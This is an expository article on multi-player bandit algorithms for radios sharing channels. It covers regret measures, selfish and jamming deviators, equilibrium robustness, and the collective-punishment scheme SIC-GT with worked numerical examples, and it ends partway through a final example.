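# Collective punishment among cooperating learning agents, and the linear regret it costs the punishers

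## Cooperating learners, deviation and regret

Collective punishment among learning agents is a joint change of play that lowers the reward of every member of a group after one of them breaks a common rule. The group announces it in advance to deter cheating. It falls on everyone because the other members do not know who cheated or cannot hurt the cheat alone. The idea comes from the economics of repeated games, where players who meet repeatedly can threaten each other with worse treatment later. *Selfish Robustness and Equilibria in Multi-Player Bandits* (Boursier and Perchet, 2020) applies it to groups of learning algorithms and specifies an exact punishment for one algorithm, SIC-GT. If the punishers continue until the end, they lose a fixed amount in every round, so their total loss grows in proportion to the length of play, which is called linear regret.

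### Radios that share channels

In a multi-armed bandit problem, a player repeatedly chooses among K options, called arms, whose average rewards it does not know. It sees only the reward of the arm it has just chosen, so it has to divide its time between trying arms out and using the one that looks best. The version with several players grew out of work on cognitive radios, which learn about their surroundings and choose how to transmit. Boursier and Perchet (2022) explain in *A Survey on Multi-player Bandits* that licence holders leave many frequency bands largely idle, and that other devices could fill the gaps if they learned which channels were free. Moy and Besson put a standard bandit algorithm on a device in a real low-power network in Rennes, France. Within 129 transmissions, the device had reached twice the transmission rate of devices that picked their channel at random.

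The multi-player bandit models devices that interfere with each other as they learn at the same time. It has M players and K arms, where M is at most K, and lasts T rounds. In each round, the players simultaneously choose one arm each. A player alone on arm k receives a random reward between 0 and 1 with mean μ_k. If two or more players choose the same arm, they collide and all of them receive zero. The players have no separate way to communicate. The running example in this section has three radios and five channels, on which a lone transmission succeeds with probability 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3.

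How hard the problem is depends a good deal on what a player observes after each round. With full sensing it learns both the quality of its channel in that round and whether it collided. With statistic sensing it learns the channel's quality and its own reward, like a radio that listens before it transmits; if the channel was good and the reward was still zero, there must have been a collision. With no sensing it learns only its reward, and a zero could mean a bad channel or another radio. Cheap sensors that cannot listen first are in this last position. (The survey lists a fourth variant, in which players observe the collision and the reward.)

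### Two ways to count regret

Collective regret compares what the group earned with what it could have expected had it known all the means from the start. The best joint assignment puts one player on each of the M best arms, so

R_T = T × (sum of the M best means) − (reward the players earned in T rounds).

In the example, the best assignment yields 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 = 2.4 per round. If two radios collide on the best channel while the third uses the 0.8 channel, the group's expected reward in that round is 0.8 and its regret rises by 1.6.

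Some regret is unavoidable, because players must try bad arms to learn that they are bad. Anantharam, Varaiya and Walrand proved in 1987 that any algorithm that does well on every instance must, in the long run, incur collective regret of order log T, even if a central controller moves all the players. For the five channels above, their bound is roughly 3.5 × log T (with the natural logarithm), or about 48 lost transmissions in a million rounds. Decentralised players can match that growth rate even when they send each other bits by colliding on purpose, as they do in the SynCD algorithm from *Distributed Algorithms for Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits with Collision* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

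The table compares that rate with two others. The linear column shows a group that loses 0.1 per round out of the 2.4 it could earn.

| Rounds (T) | 3.5 × log T | √T | 0.1 × T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 24 | 32 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 48 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 73 | 31,623 | 100,000,000 |

At a million rounds, the linear loss is about 2,000 times the logarithmic loss. Going from a million rounds to a billion widens the gap, adding 25 units to the logarithmic loss and multiplying the linear loss by a thousand. Regret that grows more slowly than T is called sublinear, and the loss per round then tends to zero, whereas under linear regret it persists however long the players learn.

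Gan (2026), in *Square-Root Regret for Adversarial Multiplayer Bandits without Collision Information or Shared Randomness*, proved that players who cannot sense collisions can keep regret to the order of √T, up to logarithmic factors, even when channel qualities change arbitrarily from round to round, provided the changes are fixed in advance. Bubeck, Li, Peres and Sellke had earlier proved that if an adversary sets the rewards in response to the players' past choices, two players without shared randomness can do no better than linear regret on three arms, even when they observe their collisions.

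*Distributed No-Regret Learning in Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu and Zhao, 2020) defines a player's external regret as the reward it would have collected by playing the best single action in every round, with the others' actions unchanged, minus the reward it did collect. An algorithm has "no regret" if this difference grows sublinearly whatever the others do. Suppose the three radios have settled on the three best channels. The radio on the 0.7 channel earns least, but its external regret is zero, because it would have collided in every round on either better channel and the free channels are worse. If it sat on the 0.5 channel while the 0.7 channel was empty, its external regret would be 0.2 per round, or 200,000 over a million rounds.

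### Who deviates, and why

SynCD's logarithmic regret guarantee holds only if every player runs the common algorithm. A player who does not is a deviator, whatever the reason, but how the others can respond depends on that reason.

A selfish player deviates to raise its own reward. Suppose the radios take turns on the three best channels, each earning 0.8 per round on average, until one of them stays on the 0.9 channel permanently. At first this hurts it too, because it collides whenever another radio's turn comes. But if the others follow a rule of leaving a channel on which they keep getting zeros, they will soon leave it alone there, and it earns 0.9 per round, a gain of 100,000 over a million rounds. Collective regret barely changes, because the other two share the 0.8 and 0.7 channels and the group still collects 2.4 per round. Free-riding is a less conspicuous form of deviation. *Collaborating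 in Multi-Armed Bandits with Strategic Agents* (Barnea, Schlisselberg and Mansour, 2026) studies learners who share information and never collide, but who would each rather have the others make the trials that sacrifice reward. Its examples are hospitals in a distributed clinical trial, drivers whose data improve a navigation service, and language-model agents working on similar tasks for different users.

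An attacker wants the other agents to earn less, even if it earns less itself. In the radio literature, such an attacker is called a jammer, and it may target the best channels just to make transmissions fail. Hu, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Robust Decentralized Multi-armed Bandits*, allow for "Byzantine" agents, which may choose any arm and send false information to their neighbours.

The remaining kind of deviator runs a different algorithm without meaning to harm the others. It might be a device from another manufacturer, or one that joined the network late and is out of step. UCB, the standard single-player method, always picks the arm with the highest optimistic estimate of its mean. When Besson and Kaufmann let every player run UCB separately, the results were good on average, but in some runs regret appeared to grow linearly. A simulation in *Meet Me at the Arm* (2025), with four players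 and five arms that could each serve two players at once, suggests why. Two players with identical observations choose the same arm, get the same result and choose the same arm again, possibly forever. Beyond 400,000 rounds, the UCB players' average regret was clearly worse than that of the cooperative algorithm in the same test, and it varied far more between runs.

These distinctions matter because a defence against one kind of deviator can leave an algorithm vulnerable to another. Boursier and Perchet point out that an algorithm robust to jammers must stop using the best arm when someone jams it. A selfish player can then pose as a jammer and have the best arm to itself. An algorithm robust to selfish players must keep playing the contested arm, so that a selfish player gains nothing by occupying it. Against a real jammer, it would keep losing rewards indefinitely.

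### When deviating does not pay

The ε-Nash equilibrium is a standard test of robustness for selfish players. A set of strategies, one for each player, is an ε-Nash equilibrium if no player can raise its expected total reward by more than ε by changing its own strategy while the others keep to theirs. Setting ε = 0 gives the ordinary Nash equilibrium, which learners can rarely expect to reach because exploring gives up some reward. A player who already knew the good arms, or could infer them from the others' behaviour, would gain a little by skipping its share of the exploration.

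The strength of the guarantee therefore depends on how ε grows with the horizon. Suppose ε equals 100 × log T. Over a million rounds, a deviator can then gain at most about 1,380, which is less than 0.2% of the 800,000 it earns by taking its turn with the others. Over a billion rounds, the share is below 0.001%. An ε of order log T counts as robust because the gain per round tends to zero, so almost any drawback to cheating will outweigh it. The radio that held on to the best channel gained 0.1 in every round, so a protocol that lets it do so is an equilibrium only for an ε proportional to T, which guarantees very little. The argument for robustness needs a long horizon. At a thousand rounds, 100 × log T is about 690, most of the 800 that an honest player could earn, and the constants in published bounds can be large.

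An ε-Nash equilibrium does not protect players from an attacker who is willing to lose reward to hurt them, so Boursier and Perchet add a second property. A set of strategies is (α, ε)-stable if a deviator who reduces another player's reward by l also loses at least αl of its own, up to a slack of ε.

### Deterrence and grim trigger

One way to make deviation unprofitable is to follow it with a loss that outweighs the immediate gain. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, for example, two players each choose to cooperate or defect in every round. If both cooperate, each earns 2, and if both defect, each earns 1. If only one defects, the defector earns 3 and the other earns 0. In a single round, defecting earns a player more whatever the other does, so two self-interested players both defect and earn 1 each.

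Suppose the two players repeat the game and both follow grim trigger, cooperating until the first defection and then defecting in all remaining rounds. A player who defects first gains one unit in that round and loses one unit in every later round. If ten rounds remain after the defection, the player gains 1 unit and loses 10.

The classic source for such strategies is Friedman's *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (1971). A supergame is a game that repeats without end. Friedman showed that players who care enough about the future can sustain any outcome they all prefer to an equilibrium of the single round, by threatening to play that equilibrium forever if anyone deviates. If a unit of reward in the next round is worth δ units today, the deviator loses δ + δ² + δ³ + … = δ/(1 − δ) to the punishment. This equals the gain of 1 from deviating when δ is one half. *Test-then-Punish*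 (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) gives a general threshold for δ that is sufficient when players see every deviation immediately. It is the best possible one-round payoff minus the cooperative payoff, divided by the best payoff minus the punishment payoff. In the example this is (3 − 2)/(3 − 1), again one half. A harsher punishment lowers the threshold, so it can deter less patient players.

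Learning algorithms usually run for a fixed number of rounds, and defection in the last round can't be punished. Both players know this, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, note that with a fixed finite horizon the only exact equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma is to defect in every round. Allowing a small ε removes most of the problem. If rewards in all rounds count equally, the best deviation from grim trigger is to defect only in the final round, for a gain of 1, so the pair of strategies is an ε-Nash equilibrium with ε = 1 however long the game lasts. Roy Radner reached a similar result for cartels in *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite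 lives* (2009, first published in 1980). Firms content to come close to their best response can sustain a cartel for any given duration, provided the industry lasts long compared with the number of firms. With many firms and a short life, every such equilibrium is close to ordinary competition.

External regret holds the other player's actions fixed, so it leaves out the reaction on which the threat of punishment depends. Two players who cooperate for a million rounds each have an external regret of a million, because defecting against an opponent who always cooperated would have earned one more unit every round. Once a defection has triggered the punishment, both defect forever and add no more external regret, although each earns half as much as before. Other regret measures, designed for opponents who react, take the reaction into account.

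When the threat fails, both players lose. If one player defects in round 1,000 of a million, it gains 1 in that round but loses 999,000 over the rest, so it would have done better to cooperate. The other player loses 2 in that round and the same 999,000 afterwards, although it only followed the rule. In a group of radios that cannot tell who caused a collision, every member would be in the second player's position. A threat that works causes no losses, because nobody has to carry it out, but an attacker may not care about it and a device running plain UCB does not respond to it.

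## Deciding whether punishment is needed and possible

A group that can make cheating unprofitable without threatening punishment never has to punish anyone. Without such a threat, most cooperative bandit algorithms let a cheater gain a fixed amount in every round.

### How cooperative algorithms reward cheating

Boursier and Perchet trace part of the problem to the messages players send each other. Many fast algorithms let players pool their estimates, and a player can lie about its own. Suppose the three radios average their estimates of each channel and then use the three channels with the highest averages. One radio reports 0 for the 0.9 channel and 1 for the 0.5 channel. The averages for these channels are then 0.6 and 0.67, so the group drops its best channel and keeps its fourth-best. The liar has the 0.9 channel to itself, while the other two take turns on the 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5 channels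 and earn 0.67 per round instead of 0.8. A cheat can also anonymously alter other players' messages by colliding with them. If a leader collects the estimates and tells the rest which arms to use, a cheat will try to become the leader.

The way players divide up the arms is another weak point. In a common routine called Musical Chairs, each player tries the good arms at random and stays on the first one where it does not collide. An honest radio is equally likely to end up on each of the three good channels, so its expected reward is 0.8 per round. A radio that has already identified the best channel can go straight there and stay despite collisions. It then earns 0.9 per round, because the others collide with it whenever they try that channel and so settle elsewhere.

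Other algorithms are first-come, first-served. Each player explores until it is confident that an arm is good and free, then keeps it to the end. A player that stops exploring early may misjudge the arms, but the risk is usually worth taking. If it settles on the 0.9 channel with probability 0.8 and on the 0.7 channel otherwise, it earns 0.86 on average.

Rigging the assignment and committing early benefit a player only because each player keeps one arm permanently. Musical Chairs is fair in that all honest players have the same expected reward beforehand, but afterwards one radio has the 0.9 channel and another the 0.7 channel. The Boursier and Perchet survey describes a stronger kind of fairness, in which all players actually earn the same in the long run. Players can achieve this by taking turns on the M best arms. Every position in the rotation then yields an average of 0.8, so players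 have no reason to compete for a particular one.

Turn-taking alone does not stop a radio from staying on the 0.9 channel, and the radio gains by staying if the others leave after repeated zeros. If the others keep to their turns, the radio transmits alone only on its own turn, one round in three, and averages 0.3 per round instead of 0.8.

### A rotation that ignores collisions

Boursier and Perchet's Selfish-Robust MMAB combines turn-taking with a refusal to give way, and it has no punishment phase. It works under statistic sensing, where a player sees both the quality of its arm and its own reward.

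1. The players count themselves. Each chooses arms uniformly at random and records how often it collides. With M players the probability of a collision is 1 − (1 − 1/K)^(M−1), which on five channels is 0.2 for two radios and 0.36 for three, so the observed frequency reveals M.
2. The players run Musical Chairs on the arms numbered 1 to M, and the arm on which a player settles gives it its rank. Waiting periods before and after allow for players who finish at different times.
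3. For the rest of the game, each player cycles through the M arms that look best to it, starting from a position that depends on its rank. When it reaches the worst of these arms, it sometimes tries another arm that might still turn out to be better.

A cheat could try to distort the count by staying on the 0.9 channel. Players detect collisions more often on a good channel than on a bad one, so a single frequency pooled across channels would be too high. The players therefore estimate the frequency separately on each channel and average the estimates. Since the cheat can occupy only one channel per round, this average has the same expected value whichever channel the cheat chooses.

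This protection makes the count slow. The algorithm requires 39² × K² × log T usable observations on every channel. For the five channels and a million rounds, that is about 525,000 per channel, and the radios would need almost nine million rounds to collect them on the 0.3 channel. Over a billion rounds, the count takes about 13 million, or 1.3% of them.

In the third step nobody reacts to collisions, so a cheat cannot drive anyone away. If the other players have correctly identified the M best arms, they occupy all but one of them in each round, leaving free only the arm the cheat is supposed to use. Over M rounds the cheat can at best collect the reward of each good arm once, which is what an honest player earns. The cheat can gain only during the first two steps, by skipping exploration, or in rounds when another player has misjudged the arms. Boursier and Perchet proved that these gains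 add up to an ε of order log T, even for a cheat who knows all the means from the start.

The algorithm is also (α, ε)-stable with α = μ(M)/μ(1), the M-th best mean divided by the best. To hurt another radio, a deviator has to leave its own channel and collide. It loses the least relative to the harm it causes when it gives up a turn on the 0.7 channel to block one on the 0.9 channel, so α is 0.7/0.9 ≈ 0.78 in the example.

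Collective regret is logarithmic too, but every player explores for itself, which multiplies the regret from exploration by M. After the start-up phase, the three radios lose about 10.4 × log T transmissions, or 144 in a million rounds, while a central controller would lose about 48. Besson and Kaufmann showed that algorithms that ignore collisions cannot do better. A group that shares its statistics could avoid most of the 96 extra losses, but it would have to protect its messages from cheats.

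### Settling for the selfish outcome

In some systems, players who choose the same arm share its reward. Video creators who pick the same topic, for example, divide its audience. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Competing for Shareable Arms in Multi-Player Multi-Armed Bandits*, assume that colliding players receive equal shares on average. Their algorithm, SMAA, steers the players to a division of the arms that no selfish player would want to leave. With N players, the number on arm k is

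m_k = ⌊μ_k / z*⌋,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and z* is the largest z for which the numbers ⌊μ_k / z⌋ add up to at least N. In other words, each arm takes as many players as it can pay at least z* each.

With three players and arms with means 1, 0.4 and 0.2, a threshold of z = 0.4 gives the best arm room for two players, the middle arm room for one and the worst arm room for none. Any higher threshold would leave fewer than three places. Two players earn 0.5 each on the best arm and one earns 0.4 on the middle arm, for a total of 1.4. The group would earn 1.6 if one of the players on the best arm moved to the worst arm, but that player's earnings would drop from 0.5 to 0.2.

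SMAA uses the same kind of rotation as Selfish-Robust MMAB. Each player computes the equilibrium from its own estimates and cycles through a list that contains each arm once for every player it should hold. In the example, the list is arm 1, arm 1, arm 2. If all players follow the algorithm, each one's regret and the number of rounds out of equilibrium are both O(log T). Regret here is measured against the player's own best choice in each round, given where the others are, so the missing 0.2 does not count. A deviator can gain at most O(log T). Protection against attackers may be much weaker, because the constant that plays the role of α is the smallest difference between two possible shares, divided by z*, which is close to zero when two shares nearly coincide.

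Xu and colleagues tested SMAA on ten arms with 8 and with 20 players over 500,000 rounds, and it had lower regret than every algorithm they compared it with. Convergence can still be slow. With 25 arms and 8 players who had to work out how many players there were and their ranks, 14% of the rounds were out of equilibrium.

Whether the selfish outcome is good enough depends on how much reward it wastes. The price of anarchy measures this as the best possible total reward divided by the total in the worst equilibrium. With equal sharing, it never exceeds (N + min(K, N) − 1)/N, which is below 2. In the example, it is 1.6/1.4, or about 1.14.

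When collisions destroy the reward, there may be no such limit. *Approximating Optimal Policies in Heterogeneous Asynchronous Multi-player Bandits* (Arroues-Paykin, Boursier and Perchet, 2026) studies devices that know the channel means but are active only part of the time. Suppose ten devices, each active half the time, choose between a perfect channel and one that works about once in a million rounds. All ten choose the perfect channel, where a transmission succeeds only if exactly one device is active, which happens in about 1% of rounds. If only one device used that channel, it would succeed half the time. The ratio between these two success rates grows without bound as the number of devices increases.

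They also proved that the loss stays small when the channels are similar and not overloaded. For 250 devices, each active 1% of the time, on five channels with means between 0.7 and 0.9, their bound puts the optimum at most 31% above the worst equilibrium. A designer could then let the devices act selfishly, with no threat of punishment.

### Payments and exclusion

Where selfish play is too wasteful, the group may have alternatives to collective punishment. Li and Duan (2025), in *Competitive Multi-armed Bandit Games for Resource Sharing*, study players who compete for an arm that serves one of them at random. They proved that the price of anarchy can be infinite and that no scheme that only controls information can reduce it, because players misreport what they have seen. Their mechanism reaches the optimum by adding payments that make honest reports worthwhile. It needs a planner who can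 collect and pay out money, which a network of cheap radios may not have.

If the group can identify an agent that cheats, it can exclude that agent. In CAOS, the mechanism of Barnea and colleagues, agents first reveal which arm they played and then exchange rewards only with those who followed the plan. If they exchanged rewards first, an agent could play whichever arm it preferred, collect the others' data and then leave. An agent caught deviating learns alone from then on, while the others continue to share. No agent gains by deviating, and with UCB as the underlying algorithm, each agent's regret falls in proportion to the size of the group.

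CAOS requires that agents can verify each other's actions and rewards, for instance through signatures from the environment. The group must also have something to withhold. Radios can refuse to share data with a cheating radio, but they cannot keep that radio off a channel or tell from a collision who caused it.

### Selfish players and attackers call for opposite rules

Choosing the wrong rule lowers rewards even with three radios. The table shows average rewards per round when one radio stays on the 0.9 channel.

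| Response of the other two radios | Deviator earns | Each of the others earns |
|---|---|---|
| Yield, and take turns on the 0.8 and 0.7 channels | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| Contest, and keep to the three-way rotation | 0.3 | 0.5 |

A selfish radio earns 0.8 per round if it behaves honestly. If it deviates, it earns 0.9 when the others yield and 0.3 when they contest. Over a million rounds against an attacker, each honest radio loses 50,000 transmissions by yielding and 300,000 by contesting.

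Yielding also has limits, because an attacker can follow the group to the next channel. According to the Boursier and Perchet survey, unrestricted jammers can adapt to the other players and cause enormous losses. Sawant and colleagues (2019) therefore assumed that jammers choose at random among a fixed number of the best arms. The group has to decide in advance which kind of deviator it expects, because both kinds look the same on the contested channel.

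### Two cases in which no algorithm is robust

Boursier and Perchet proved that when players see only their own reward (no sensing), no algorithm can have both sublinear collective regret on every problem and an ε that grows more slowly than T.

In one case, there are three radios and the five usual channels, but one radio cheats by transmitting on the 0.9 channel in every round. In the other case, there are only two radios, both honest, and the 0.9 channel is dead. The honest radios receive only zeros on that channel in both cases, so they behave the same way. If their regret is sublinear when the channel is dead, they must almost stop using it. They then also leave it to the cheat, who earns 0.9 per round. If all three had been honest, they would have earned at most 2.4 per round between them, so at least one would have earned 0.8 or less. That radio can gain at least 0.1 per round by cheating.

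Threatening punishment does not help here because no signal can reliably trigger it. A group that punished long runs of zeros would also punish when a channel is dead, and would then suffer linear regret with no cheat present. The argument does not cover a group that knows its size, because the two situations differ in the number of players. The cheat must also know which channel is best, unless that channel is at least K times better than the next, in which case the cheat also benefits from committing to a random channel. Boursier and Perchet leave open whether an algorithm can be robust against cheats restricted to more reasonable strategies.

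The second impossibility arises when an arm's value differs among players, as when two radios are in different places, and it holds even under full sensing. Suppose radio A succeeds with probability 0.5 on channel 1 and 0.4 on channel 2, and radio B with probability 0.9 and 0.5. The best assignment gives channel 1 to B and channel 2 to A, for a total of 1.3, while the reverse yields 1.0.

A could instead behave exactly as the common algorithm prescribes for a radio that always succeeds on channel 1 and never on channel 2. If those were A's true values, the best assignment would give it channel 1, for a total of 1.5 instead of 0.9. An algorithm with sublinear regret on every problem must find that assignment, and B cannot tell that A is pretending because it never sees what A receives. A would then get 0.5 per round instead of 0.4, B would get 0.5 instead of 0.9, and the group would lose 0.3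 per round.

A follows the protocol exactly but uses false values, so the group has no deviation to detect. Boursier and Perchet relate the result to Zhou's 1990 theorem that, with three or more players, no random assignment rule can simultaneously treat players with the same values equally, make honesty every player's best strategy, and always avoid waste.

### Random serial dictatorship as the benchmark

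If selfish players make the optimum unattainable, the group's regret has to be measured against another standard. Boursier and Perchet use random serial dictatorship (RSD), which puts the players in a random order. The first player takes its favourite arm, the second takes its favourite of the rest, and so on. A player cannot gain by lying about its preferences, because its reports do not affect its place in the order and truthful reports get it its favourite of the arms that are left.

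In the example with two radios, each radio chooses first half the time. The total reward per round is 1.0 when A chooses first and takes channel 1, and 1.3 when B chooses first. The average is 1.15, so RSD-regret over T rounds is T × 1.15 minus the reward the group earns. A group with no RSD-regret still earns 0.15 less per round than the true optimum of 1.3, or 150,000 less over a million rounds. This is linear regret in the ordinary sense, but the new benchmark doesn't count it.

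RSD's general guarantee is weak. If the best assignment yields U, RSD yields at least U²/(eM) on average, where e is about 2.72. That is 0.31 in the example, far below the actual 1.15. But no rule under which honesty is always best can guarantee more than U²/M, so RSD's guarantee is within a factor of e of the best possible for such rules.

Players can learn such an assignment quickly when something enforces the order. In *Optimal Analysis for Bandit Learning in Matching Markets with Serial Dictatorship* (2025), all arms rank the players in the same way, and the regret is of order N log T/Δ² + K log T/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference between a player's values for two arms. This regret matches the known lower bound. Radio channels have no such ranking. If a radio takes a channel out of turn, it and the rightful user both get zero, so the players have to enforce the order themselves. RSD-GT,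 Boursier and Perchet's algorithm for this case, enforces the order with a threat of punishment, but its guarantee holds only if the arms' values differ little from player to player.

### When to consider punishment

Collective punishment is worth considering if all of these conditions hold:

- The group gains a good deal from a protocol that a cheat could exploit. Under statistic sensing, Selfish-Robust MMAB already limits a cheat's gain to order log T, so a threat would mainly protect the savings from shared statistics, as it does in SIC-GT.
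- Selfish play would waste much more reward than the group can accept. With equal sharing or similar, lightly used channels, it may not.
- Deviations leave traces that honest play and bad channels do not. Players who see only their own rewards usually lack such evidence, and a player who misstates its private values leaves none.
- The group cannot identify the deviator and exclude it, or charge it for the damage.
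- Likely deviators want reward for themselves and take the threat into account.
- The punishers can hold any player below its cooperative reward, whichever arm it chooses. For this they need a fair idea of what each arm is worth to that player.
- After detection, enough rounds remain for the punishment to cost the deviator more than it gained.

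## Detecting a deviation and punishing it together

Boursier and Perchet designed SIC-GT for settings where players observe every collision (full sensing) and each arm has the same mean for every player. The algorithm builds on SIC-MMAB, an earlier cooperative algorithm in which players pool their estimates by sending messages through deliberate collisions, and adds a threat of punishment to protect those messages.

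### Counting the players and choosing two leaders

At the start, each player chooses channels uniformly at random for 12e × K² × log T rounds and counts its collisions. With K = 5 channels and T = 1,000,000 rounds, this takes about 11,300 rounds. Selfish-Robust MMAB would need almost nine million because its players cannot see a collision on a bad channel.

A cheat cannot distort the count. Let q_k be the probability that the cheat is on arm k. An honest player on arm k avoids a collision if the other M − 2 honest players and the cheat are all on other arms, which has probability (1 − 1/K)^(M−2) × (1 − q_k). The honest player is equally likely to be on any of the K arms, and the q_k sum to 1, so 1 − q_k averages 1 − 1/K. The overall probability of no collision is therefore (1 − 1/K)^(M−1), however the cheat behaves.

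The players then obtain their ranks from K × log T rounds of Musical Chairs, as in Selfish-Robust MMAB. The players ranked 1 and 2 become leaders, who will collect everyone's estimates. A cheat can easily become a leader by staying on arm 1 until the others settle elsewhere, so SIC-GT has two leaders who check each other. With n + 1 leaders, the scheme withstands n cheats, provided the players know M in advance, since several cheats together can distort the count of players.

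### Exploring in phases

Exploration proceeds in phases p = 0, 1, 2, …. In phase p, each player tries every undecided arm 2^p times, on a schedule that avoids collisions. The players then send their average rewards to both leaders, who decide which arms clearly belong to the M best and which clearly do not. The group keeps using the accepted arms and drops the rejected ones. Once the group has accepted M arms, the players rotate over them for the rest of the game, and each earns the mean of the M best arms, μ̄. For the three radios, μ̄ is 0.8.

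Exploration phases double in length, while the messages grow by only one binary digit per phase. With three radios and five channels, phase 10 has about 5,100 rounds of exploration and at most about 1,300 of messages. In phase 14, when only two channels are still undecided, the figures are about 98,000 and 1,800.

### Messages made of collisions

Each player's home arm is the arm whose number equals the player's rank. A player stays on its home arm to receive a message. The sender transmits a 1 by moving to the receiver's arm, which causes a collision, and a 0 by staying on its own arm. Before sending an average reward, the sender randomly rounds it up or down to a multiple of 2^(−p), with probabilities that keep the expected value the same. The rounded number fits into p + 1 binary digits.

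A cheat can tamper with a message by pulling the same arm as the receiver while the sender is transmitting a 0. The receiver detects a collision and reads a 1. The cheat cannot turn a 1 into a 0, because it cannot undo a collision between the sender and the receiver.

SIC-GT uses this asymmetry to detect tampering. Suppose that in phase 3 a radio wants to report an average of 0.625. The four digits stand for 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, so it sends 0101. A cheat collides with the leader during the third digit, and the leader reads 0111, or 0.875. The leader then sends this number back in the same way. The cheat can't change the third digit back to a 0, so the sender receives a 1 where it sent a 0. If the cheat tampers only with the return message, the sender also sees an extra 1. The sender can therefore detect any change by comparing what came back with what it sent.

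### False reports and dishonest leaders

This check does not stop a player from lying about its own estimates. A cheating player might send different numbers to the two leaders so that they reach different conclusions. The leaders therefore send each other every number they receive, and a mismatch triggers the punishment.

A cheat might instead send the same false number to both leaders. To guard against this, the leaders discard the highest and lowest reports for each arm and average the remaining M − 2, so SIC-GT needs at least three players. In the earlier example, one radio reported 0 for the 0.9 channel and 1 for the 0.5 channel. If the other two radios report accurately, the leaders discard the false report and one accurate report for each channel. This leaves 0.9 and 0.5, so the lie has no effect.

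A more moderate lie may survive the trimming, but it cannot do much harm. The more the cheat exaggerates, the higher the trimmed average, until its report becomes the highest and drops out. The result then equals the average of the honest reports without the lowest of them. In the same way, an understatement can at most bring the result down to the average of the honest reports without the highest. With high probability, the error in every phase is therefore less than

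4 × √(log T / ((M − 2) × 2^(p+1))),

whatever the cheat reports. The leaders allow for an error of this size when they accept or reject an arm.

A leader could also lie about which arms were accepted or rejected, so both leaders announce the decision. They first signal how many arms they will announce by repeatedly pulling the arm with that number. They then repeatedly pull each accepted or rejected arm in turn, while the other players cycle through all K arms and note where they collide. If the leaders disagree, at least one player notices inconsistent collisions.

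### Raising the alarm

A player that detects a deviation has to tell the others. Each communication phase begins with K rounds for this purpose. Normally the players move from arm to arm in these rounds without colliding, but a player raising the alarm stays on its home arm, so the others collide with it as they pass. During exploration and the final rotation, a player can raise the alarm by staying on one arm for M rounds, because the honest schedule has no collisions in those rounds. A cheat cannot suppress the alarm, again because it cannot undo a collision.

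Once the alarm has spread, the players follow grim trigger and punish until round T, even if the deviator behaves perfectly afterwards. A single deliberate collision during exploration or rotation is enough to start the punishment, which makes it easy for an attacker to provoke.

### Why the punishment falls on everyone

The players learn from the alarm that someone has deviated, but not who. Suppose radio A sends 0101 to leader B and gets back 0111. Radio C may have collided with B during the message, or B may have falsified the reply, and A observes the same thing either way. An honest B cannot tell whether C tampered with the message or A sent 0111 and then raised a false alarm.

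The punishment must work against any member of the group, because accusations would not reliably identify the deviator. A cheat could just as easily accuse an honest player. In SIC-GT, all honest players follow the same rule, so any deviator faces M − 1 punishers who choose their arms in the same way.

### How often to occupy each arm

The punishers can reduce the deviator's reward only by colliding with it. In a simple method, each punisher chooses an arm uniformly at random in every round. A deviator on the best arm is then alone with probability (1 − 1/K)^(M−1), which Boursier and Perchet call γ. It earns γ times the best mean, which is less than μ̄ if the arms are similar. For the three radios, γ is 0.64, so a deviator on the 0.9 channel earns 0.576 per round instead of 0.8. But if one arm is far better than the rest, the deviator can earn more under this punishment than it did by cooperating.

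The punishers therefore have to occupy good arms more often than bad ones. To find out how often, suppose that each of the M − 1 punishers independently chooses arm k with probability p_k. The arm is free with probability (1 − p_k)^(M−1), so a deviator who chooses it expects

μ_k × (1 − p_k)^(M−1).

The aim is to hold this to γμ̄ on every arm. Setting the expression equal to γμ̄ and solving for p_k gives 1 − (γμ̄/μ_k)^(1/(M−1)). If an arm's mean is already below γμ̄, this number is negative and the punishers can leave the arm alone. The rule for every arm is therefore

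p_k = max(0, 1 − (γμ̄/μ_k)^(1/(M−1))).

On every arm that the punishers occupy with this probability, the deviator earns exactly γμ̄. On the others it earns no more than the arm's mean, which is at most γμ̄. Switching between arms does not help, because the average of rewards that are each at most γμ̄ is also at most γμ̄. The deviator also cannot predict which arms the punishers will choose, since they draw afresh in every round. If they choose an arm with probability higher than p_k, the deviator earns even less on it.

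### Why the probabilities fit

A punisher can follow this rule only if the p_k add up to at most 1. Boursier and Perchet prove this in their Lemma 13. Let S be the set of arms with p_k above zero, s their number and μ̄_S their mean. The formula for p_k rises ever more slowly as μ_k increases, so for a given mean the total is largest when all the arms in S are equally good. This gives

sum of p_k ≤ s × (1 − (γμ̄/μ̄_S)^(1/(M−1))).

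If S contains more than M arms, it includes the M best and some worse ones, so μ̄_S is at most μ̄. The bound is then at most s × (1 − γ^(1/(M−1))). Since γ^(1/(M−1)) is 1 − 1/K, this equals s/K, which is at most 1.

If S contains M arms or fewer, their means add up to at most the total of the M best, so μ̄/μ̄_S is at least s/M. The sum of the p_k is then at most s × (1 − (γs/M)^(1/(M−1))). This is at most 1 if

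(1/s) × (1 − 1/s)^(M−1) ≤ γ/M.

The expression x(1 − x)^(M−1) is largest at x = 1/M, where it equals (1/M) × (1 − 1/M)^(M−1). Because M is at most K, this maximum is no more than (1/M) × (1 − 1/K)^(M−1), which is γ/M.

This γ is the lowest value that works for every set of arms. When all K arms are equally good, each p_k is exactly 1/K and the probabilities add up to exactly 1. A lower cap would require them to add up to more than 1.

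### An example with one very good arm

Suppose three players use four arms with means 0.9, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If they rotate over the three best arms, each earns (0.9 + 0.3 + 0.2)/3 ≈ 0.467 per round. Here γ is (3/4)² = 0.5625. If the punishers choose arms uniformly at random, a deviator on the best arm earns 0.9 × 0.5625 ≈ 0.506 per round, which is more than it would earn by cooperating.

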